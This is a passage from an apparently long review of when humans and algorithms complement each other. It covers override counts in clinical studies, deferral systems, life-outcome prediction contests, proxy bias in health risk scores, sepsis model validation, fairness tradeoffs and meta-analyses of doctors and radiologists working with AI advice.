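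The theorem concerns guarantees, and Peng and colleagues do not estimate how often averaging fails in real decisions. Combining judgements can work well when the errors are independent, as in a jury whose members decide separately, or when someone has data on how the parties' predictions relate to the outcomes. The theorem also does not apply to a reviewer who looks at the case file, because that reviewer uses more than the two probabilities.

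### Counting right and wrong overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, deal with that freer kind of reviewer. They make no assumption about how the reviewer decides and look only at who was right. A person first judges a case alone, then sees the machine's answer, then makes a final decision. Suppose that whenever the two agree, the final decision follows them. The team can then differ from the machine only through overrides, and from the person only through adoptions, where the person switches to the machine's answer. It follows that

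team's correct decisions − machine's correct decisions = right overrides − wrong overrides,

team's correct decisions − person's correct decisions = right adoptions − wrong adoptions.

Synergy therefore occurs exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones and right adoptions outnumber wrong ones. If people sometimes reject an answer that they and the machine agree on, the same calculation works if we add the cases where rejecting it was right to both lines and subtract the cases where rejecting it was wrong.

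This analysis can only be done afterwards, but it shows where a team went wrong. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven clinical data sets, five of which used a simulated AI.

| Task | AI | Overrides, right / wrong | Adoptions, right / wrong | Person | Machine | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | Simulated | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
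| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | Simulated | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation, endoscopy | Simulated | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | Simulated | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | Real | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | Real | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | 77% | 73% | 80% |

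For the knee scans, radiologists overrode the machine correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, so the team was right in 77 per cent of decisions, when the machine alone would have been right in 80 per cent. Yet at least one of the two was right in about 95 per cent of the 1,548 decisions, so the team could have done much better if the radiologists had had a way to tell which answer to believe.

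In the colorectal study there were more disagreements, and the endoscopists handled them better. When they overrode the machine, they were right almost four times as often as they were wrong, and they were also right more often than wrong when they adopted its answer. Together they and the machine reached 80 per cent accuracy, against 77 for the endoscopists alone and 73 for the machine alone. The endoscopists also changed answers on which they and the machine had agreed, rightly 245 times and wrongly 173 times, which added slightly to the gain.

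Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, including both that used a real AI. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The largest gain, in spinal X-rays, came from only 288 decisions on 12 images. The other five studies used a simulated AI whose designers chose its mistakes, so these studies may not show how much clinicians' errors overlap with those of a real system.

The counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that people lost accuracy in the four failures because they changed their minds too seldom. This fits the data better than the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a clearly better machine discourages people from correcting it. In all four, clinicians kept their own answer in at least two thirds of disagreements with the machine. Radiologists reading knee scans who were right at first switched to the machine's wrong answer in only 21 of 223 cases.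 Those who were wrong at first kept their answer in 238 of the 284 cases where the machine was right.

This also helps to explain why the machine was more accurate than the clinicians in every study in the table where synergy failed, and less accurate in every study where it appeared. For someone who never gives way to the machine, right overrides minus wrong ones equals the person's correct answers minus the machine's. Stubborn reviewers can therefore pass the override test only if they are already more accurate than the machine, and even then they do no better than they would alone. To improve on a more accurate machine, a reviewer has to accept its answers often and override it in the right cases.

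### A machine of unknown quality

Someone who asks a new language model to forecast the result of an experiment nobody has run yet cannot check how accurate the model is, whereas doctors in a study can find out the machine's accuracy afterwards. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when such a user can be sure of gaining from the model's forecasts, so it concerns augmentation rather than synergy.

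The user in this model knows how reliable their own forecasts are and can see how closely the machine's forecasts follow their own, since querying the machine is easy. But they don't know how closely the machine's forecasts follow the truth. If they did, they could give the machine's new information the right weight and gain from almost any machine that was not entirely redundant. Without that knowledge, they need a rule that does at least as well as ignoring the machine in every situation they consider possible.

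Such a rule exists if the machine has at least some positive relationship with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the user's. It starts from the user's forecast, works out the part of the machine's forecast that the user's could not have predicted, and moves a cautious distance in that direction. If the errors may be positively correlated, a rule of this kind can guarantee a gain only when

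γ < δ × (variance of the noise in the user's forecasts ÷ total variance of the user's forecasts).

Here γ is the largest covariance the user thinks possible between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth. If noise makes up half the variance of the user's forecasts, γ must be less than half of δ, and if it makes up a tenth, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. Good forecasters therefore lose the guarantee if even a little of the error is shared. They may still gain from the machine, but they cannot be certain of it in advance.

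Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly the errors of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, correlated with those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of results from 43 social science survey experiments.

The first figure may be too high. The human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Errors this large from both people and a model may come partly from how the researchers matched or scored the questions. The second figure looks more believable and is also positive, which is unfavourable.

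They also tried to change the correlation by instructing the model differently, for example to correct likely human errors or to argue against the usual view. Only one of twelve attempts made the correlation negative: the contrarian instruction on the survey experiments, which lowered it to −0.34. The model's own forecasts became less accurate but slightly more useful in combination with the human ones, as one would expect from the weighted-average formula. Combining the two cut the squared error by about 6 per cent compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

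### Dividing the cases instead

In all these methods, the person and the machine both judge every case. The alternative is to give each case to only one of them. Suppose half of an office's cases are routine and half are unusual. A machine gets 95 per cent of the routine ones right and 65 per cent of the unusual ones, while a person gets 85 per cent of both. The machine scores 80 per cent overall and the person 85. If the machine takes the routine cases and the person the unusual ones, the office scores 90 per cent, and nobody has to settle a disagreement.

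Dividing the cases also avoids automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, because the person never sees the advice. But each case then gets only one opinion. When the doctor and the program both flagged a patient, the chance of a rare disease rose to 83 per cent, which could not have happened if they had seen different patients. Someone also has to know which cases are unusual before either the person or the machine decides.

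In learning to defer, a computer learns from data which cases to pass to a person. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A classifier predicts whether the patient has pneumonia, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that prediction or pass the X-ray to a radiologist. The aim is to minimise the combined errors of the classifier and the radiologist, possibly with a limit on how many X-rays the radiologist has time to read.

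Suppose each X-ray goes to the classifier or the radiologist, whichever seems more likely to be right. Training the classifier together with the model that predicts the radiologist's errors lets the classifier concentrate its limited capacity on the X-rays it will read itself. Training them separately, with the classifier made as accurate as possible on all X-rays, wastes some of that capacity on those the radiologist will read anyway. However, a jointly trained classifier may be poor at the X-rays it passes on, which matters if the radiologist is ever unavailable.

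Joint training is computationally hard even for the simplest classifiers and rejectors, which separate cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Without a rejector, a computer can quickly find a line that separates the cases perfectly, if one exists. Mozannar and colleagues prove that when the rejector adds a second line, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, even if a perfect pair exists. Their proof assumes that NP and RP are different classes of problem, as is widely believed in computer science.

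The proof uses an extreme case in which the human expert always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only when the classifier outputs "yes" and the rejector keeps the case, so the "yes" cases must lie on the correct side of both lines. Other researchers had already shown that finding two such lines is intractable.

This limit applies to the worst case, and ordinary data may be easier to handle. Mozannar and colleagues offer two ways round it. The first is an exact search that works for data sets of moderate size. The second replaces the count of errors with a smooth approximation that a computer can reduce step by step. This approximation does not penalise the classifier for a mistake on a case the human gets right. In one test on artificial data with 1,000 examples, the best achievable error was 7.5 per cent. The exact search reached 11.2 per cent, the approximation 17.8 per cent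 and the best earlier method 21.4 per cent.

The cost of data may be a greater obstacle than the cost of computing. Each training case needs both the person's answer and the correct one. For the X-rays, that could mean one radiologist's reading plus a consensus of at least three others. An office that records only its final decisions has neither answer, so it cannot learn from its files which cases its staff judge better than the machine.

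## Audits and prediction tests: what algorithmic decisions get wrong

A reviewer can improve an algorithm's decisions only where the algorithm is wrong and the reviewer can notice the error. Some errors come from events nobody could have foreseen, and a reviewer can do little about those. Others come from what the developers chose to predict or where an organisation chose to use the result, and a more accurate model may not remove them.

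### Outcomes that are hard to predict

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, an open contest held in 2017 to find out how well anyone could predict what would happen to a child and its family. The contest used data from a study that had followed families in large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine through interviews with parents and teachers, psychological tests and home visits. For half the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, the main carer had lost a job, or the main carer had taken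 job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of guessing the average for everyone),

so a perfect entry scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The best of the 160 teams reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.05, the typical error is only 2.5 per cent smaller than that of someone who guesses the average every time. At 0.2 it is 11 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the birth and one earlier measure of the outcome, came close to the best entries and beat many of the others. Combining entries hardly helped, because they were closer to one another than to the truth.

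The organisers might have picked six unusually difficult outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) checked this by using the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and the child's height (0.62). But the child's sex and height at nine alone predicted height just as well as the chosen model. Across all outcomes, the median gain in R² over a single-variable regression was 0.01.

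These tests used a few thousand families and looked six years ahead, whereas welfare agencies often have far more records and predict only weeks or months ahead. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams could use government registers on nearly six million people. The best model from these teams found 64 per cent of those who had a child, and 55 per cent of the people it picked out had one. Training on more than about 100,000 people improved predictions very little. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on life histories did slightly worse than ordinary decision trees, though these entries date from 2024.

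A model trained on a survey of fewer than 1,000 people did at least as well as one trained on the registers, largely because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children. The register model lacked this information, which a caseworker could have learned by asking. Chance also limits how well any model can predict births. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception, and estimated that a model with full knowledge of people's intentions would have an F1 score between 0.86 and 0.94, compared with 0.76 for the best survey model. (F1 combines the share of births that a model finds with the share of its predicted births that happen.) Chance in reproduction therefore explains part of the survey model's shortfall from a perfect score of 1, and missing information, weak methods or other kinds of luck explain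 the rest.

New kinds of data may help more than new models. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study of essays by people born in Britain in 1958, found that language models could predict cognition and education from the essays about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Cognition and education are probably steadier than evictions and job losses, which can depend on events after the prediction. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families about how such surprises arise. A reviewer can't use an event that happens after the decision either, but may know about one that happens between the last data update and the decision. That event can serve as a "broken leg" in Meehl's sense.

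### The wrong target

An algorithm can predict accurately and still decide badly if it predicts a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented this in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3 per cent entered the care programme automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

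Obermeyer and colleagues compared an algorithm's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records. At the cut-off score for automatic entry to a programme of extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, and did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because Black patients received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poverty, distrust and doctors' prejudices as possible reasons. The cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were, and more accurate ones would have done the same.

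They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data and changed only the target.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in the top 3 per cent | Share of all costs in the top 3 per cent | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
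| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three look reasonable by the usual measures of accuracy, yet the choice of target nearly doubles the share of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84 per cent. Doctors' reviews had corrected only a small part of the bias. The new target may still be somewhat biased, because a chronic condition enters the record only after the patient sees a doctor.

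### A different hospital or a later year

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then tested how well it separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs for the first version ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

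One likely reason for the poor results is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise too late to be useful. In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune to data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

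| Health system | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The better model removed much of the problem, but the same score still meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more cases than it did at 14. The model did worst at the two specialist centres, whose patients were more complicated and tended to develop sepsis later in their stay. False alarms also remained common, and staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.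 More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

Accuracy can also drop at a single site over the years as old patterns stop holding. The family study could not show this because Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age at the same time. They note that a model in real use would have to predict for later years and might do worse.

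### Predictions that alter their own data

In the sepsis test, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a culture. An alert may prompt those orders, which would then count as evidence that the alert was right. The researchers found about as much sepsis after the switch to the new version as before, which suggests that the switch had little effect on the count. But the old version had already been sending alerts for years, and those may have raised the count before the switch.

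The effect can be much larger in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, these programs predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. Suppose two districts always have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records list 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. Each day the software sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, where the officers record one more, which seems to confirm the forecast. After 100 days the records list 111 offences in the first district and still only 10 in the second.

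A more powerful model trained on these records would learn the same false difference with more confidence. The police could break the loop by counting offences per day of patrol, which requires sending some patrols to the neglected district, or by relying on victims' reports, which don't depend on an officer being nearby. Those reports still have gaps, because people in some districts are less willing to call the police.

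Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which some of the algorithm's developers helped to run, the racial make-up of arrests was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the patrol areas. The trial suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both worked from police records and could have shared the same bias.

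### Language models that screen applicants

Hiring software can inherit bias from past decisions too. In a 2004 American experiment, employers called back applicants with typically White names 50 per cent more often than those with typically Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this kind of test on 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real job adverts, changing only the name within each pair, and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview.

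GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a recent field experiment found at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favoured men, while most later ones favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Audits that found language models reproduced employers' preference for White applicants are therefore a poor guide to current models. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to correct the models' behaviour explain the change, but they did not test this.

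The averages hide some arbitrary decisions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changing the name changed the answer in 15 per cent of pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name. The test made the models answer in one word without reasoning first, which may not resemble how a commercial hiring product works, and it did not examine whether they chose people who would do the job well. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The court has not yet decided whether they did.

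### Fairness conditions that conflict

Equal treatment is easy to define when two résumés differ only in the name, but harder to define when an algorithm predicts something that is more common in one group than another. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as White defendants. The developer of COMPAS replied that Black and White defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both claims could be true, as an invented example shows.

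Suppose a system flags people in two groups as likely to reoffend. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 120 |
| All people with a flag | 500 | 200 |
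| People with a flag who do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as someone like that in group B. To see why, write p for the base rate, t for the share of reoffenders whom the system flags, and v for the share of flagged people who reoffend. Flagged reoffenders make up tp of the group. They are a share v of everyone with a flag, so the system flags tp/v of the group in all, and tp(1 − v)/v of the group are people with a flag who do not reoffend. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives

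false positive rate = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

Suppose a system flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in each. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the system's false positive rates must also differ, unless every flag is correct or it flags no reoffenders. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. It follows from arithmetic, so it applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

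Someone has to choose which rate to equalise, and each choice has a drawback. If group A's false positive rate had to fall to 10 per cent while v stayed at 60 per cent, the system could flag only 125 people, and would find 75 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Better prediction reduces the conflict. If t and v were both 90 per cent, the false positive rates would be 10 and 2.5 per cent. But the family and birth contests give little reason to expect such accuracy for most events in people's lives.

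The formula does not prove that any particular system is fair, because a system can fail on all three measures at once, or its designers can choose a bad target. It also does not show that the base rates are correct. Courts usually learn of reoffending through arrests, so if the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference between 50 and 20 per cent comes from how the police make arrests.

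### Whether to decide by prediction at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan draw a more radical conclusion from such problems. They criticise using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing decisions about that person on the prediction. They argue that the usual faults of this practice, including bad proxies, changed settings and poor predictability, are so common and so hard to fix technically that developers should have to show why a system is legitimate before anyone uses it.

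Wang and her co-authors add that even a good prediction may not show what to do. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date might need a reminder or a lift, and a judge cannot tell from the probability of absence whether either would work better than jail. The health systems that Obermeyer and colleagues studied assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, but a prediction of how sick patients are does not establish that. Wang and her co-authors also object that people often cannot contest a prediction about themselves, and that applicants can learn to raise their scores without becoming better applicants. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a less sweeping remedy, a set of questions for developers and agencies about whether the task is legitimate and the data suit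 it.

Meehl's defenders reply that rejecting the algorithm usually means leaving the prediction to a person. A judge who refuses bail because a defendant seems dangerous is also making a prediction, but without recording its probability or error rate. The review Meehl cited, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent, a little more than Meehl had suggested. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners in 2006 and found a 13 per cent advantage for formulas in the most rigorous studies.

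Human inconsistency explains some of this. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had diagnosed patients from the same test scores. For most clinicians, the formula's diagnoses were more accurate than their own. Each formula was derived only from the clinician's own judgements, but it weighted the scores the same way every time.

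This strongly answers objections about accuracy, because people also struggle to predict evictions and to adjust to a new hospital. But it mostly supports simple formulas, and the Fragile Families results give an agency little reason to pay for anything more complex until it has tested the simple version. It does not answer the objection about proxies, because the pooled studies compared experts and formulas against the same recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are costs or arrests, the more accurate method may only be better at predicting the wrong thing. A shared formula's mistakes can also affect more people than one doctor's. By industry estimates, health systems apply programs like the one Obermeyer and colleagues examined to about 200 million Americans a year.

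Some decisions don't need a forecast about an individual. A city that wants to prevent evictions could help every household below a certain income, or hold a lottery among those households if money is short. Meehl's evidence is a good reason to prefer a formula to an expert's hunch when a forecast is needed, but the city would still have to show that forecasting each family's future works better than the income rule.

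## Laboratory experiments: people deciding with machine advice

An organisation that uses a formula to predict someone's future usually shows the prediction to an employee, who then decides. To test whether this improves decisions, experimenters can give the same cases to people alone, to the machine alone and to people who see the machine's advice. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on machine advice, though many did not test the machine alone.

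### The pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that they could average results from studies of diagnoses, error rates and essay quality. On average, people with AI performed better than people without it (augmentation, g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (no synergy, g = −0.23).

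Few of those experiments involved chatbots. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text or images). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report nearly the same pattern from an almost entirely different set of papers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
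| People with AI compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Number of comparisons with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely, so the change between them doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI.

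The −0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis, and these may be unusual, since the other experiments did not report how the AI did alone. The benchmark is also slightly too high, because choosing whichever of the human or the AI scored higher in an experiment favours the one that got lucky. This matters little when one is far ahead, but it makes synergy harder to detect when the two are close.

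Who was stronger alone made the largest difference in the 2024 analysis. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one team of researchers, who used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
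|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But stubbornness could produce the same pattern, as it may have in the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

The gap between human and machine forecasters can nearly close within a year. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question for May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025. An experiment on forecasting with AI advice from early 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the same task now.

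In the 2024 analysis, the effect of combining people and AI also depended on the kind of task. Together they did worse than the better of the two alone at choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), and somewhat better at creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second figure comes from 34 comparisons and could be zero, but the difference between the two effects is statistically significant. The difference may arise because creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that a person can hand to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole task and the person then chose between their answers.

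If so, dividing the work should help. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to settle the matter. The 2026 analysis found more augmentation and more synergy in experiments with some division of labour. This is only a correlation, and experimenters who divided the work may also have chosen more suitable tasks.

AI agents did most of the 2026 analysis. They followed citations to 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, and then extracted the numbers. They repeat the search on a schedule, so the averages will change as new papers appear. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, but they call this a sanity check. They also had a model from a different family check more papers, though two models can make the same mistake. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed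 papers in English. Because peer review is slow, many of those papers probably tested models that were already out of date.

In both analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular office or clinic. Single experiments that recorded what people did with the advice are more useful for understanding why adding a person so often fails to help.

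### Why radiologists did not gain from a better program

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from a pool of 324 and gave the probability of each abnormality. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI program's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the program had. Some radiologists read each patient's X-ray under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier readings. The researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

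The program was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, their estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. This supports the usual argument for keeping a person involved, since the radiologists made good use of contextual information that the program lacked.

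The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the program was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Correct reasoning would have prevented the harm, so Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the evidence:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the program) + d × log(odds from own reading).

The evidence from the program is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. For someone who reasons correctly, b and d are both 1, and the evidence includes only what they had not already learned from their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the program far too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of that reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

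An invented example shows how these errors combine. One patient in ten has a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 20 per cent chance of it. The program gives 30 per cent, based only on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 20 per cent. But compared with the base rate of 10 per cent, a prediction of 30 per cent looks like new evidence that nearly quadruples the odds. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 30 per cent.

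Giving the program too little weight would only have reduced the benefit of its advice. Some readings got worse because radiologists counted the same evidence twice, as the theory of correlation neglect predicts. Telling radiologists to trust the program more would correct the underweighting but could make the double counting more harmful.

Unless training can correct both errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend dividing the cases. For one common abnormality, if a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, the best policy in their data is for radiologists to decide about half the cases and the program to decide the rest. The radiologists would decide most of their cases without seeing the program's prediction. In the experiment, they took about 4 per cent longer when they saw it.

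These results come from a program published in 2019. The radiologists had only a short introduction to it, so longer experience might have helped. The results also concern only single diagnoses. The authors note that a program that replaces a radiologist on some X-rays may still complement radiologists in the economic sense, because the job includes many other tasks.

### Doctors with language models

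Unlike the X-ray program, a language model can explain its reasoning and answer questions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that the doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test any of these explanations, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

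Doctors gained more when they had to decide what to do for a patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 doctors, those who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to improve how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. They instructed the model to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. They used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and this time the doctors improved by 7 to 10 points. The design probably explains part of the gain, but the score without AI came from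 answers that some of the same doctors gave before they saw the model's analysis, so a second look at the case may also have helped.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six doctors, nearly all qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer.

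| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult diagnoses, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| The same cases, customised GPT-4, AI answers first (2026) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| The same cases, customised GPT-4, doctor answers first (2026) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Skin conditions, system with citations (2026) | 71% | 83% | 88% |

The last figure in the table does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the published counts. Out of 736 answers, the doctors were right 521 times alone and 608 times with help, and the system was right 644 times. When the doctors were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer 31 times and gave it up 17 times. When they were wrong and the system was right, they changed to its answer 110 times and kept their own 61 times. So they were wrong to reject its advice about twice as often as they were right to. They also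 gave up six correct answers that matched the system's.

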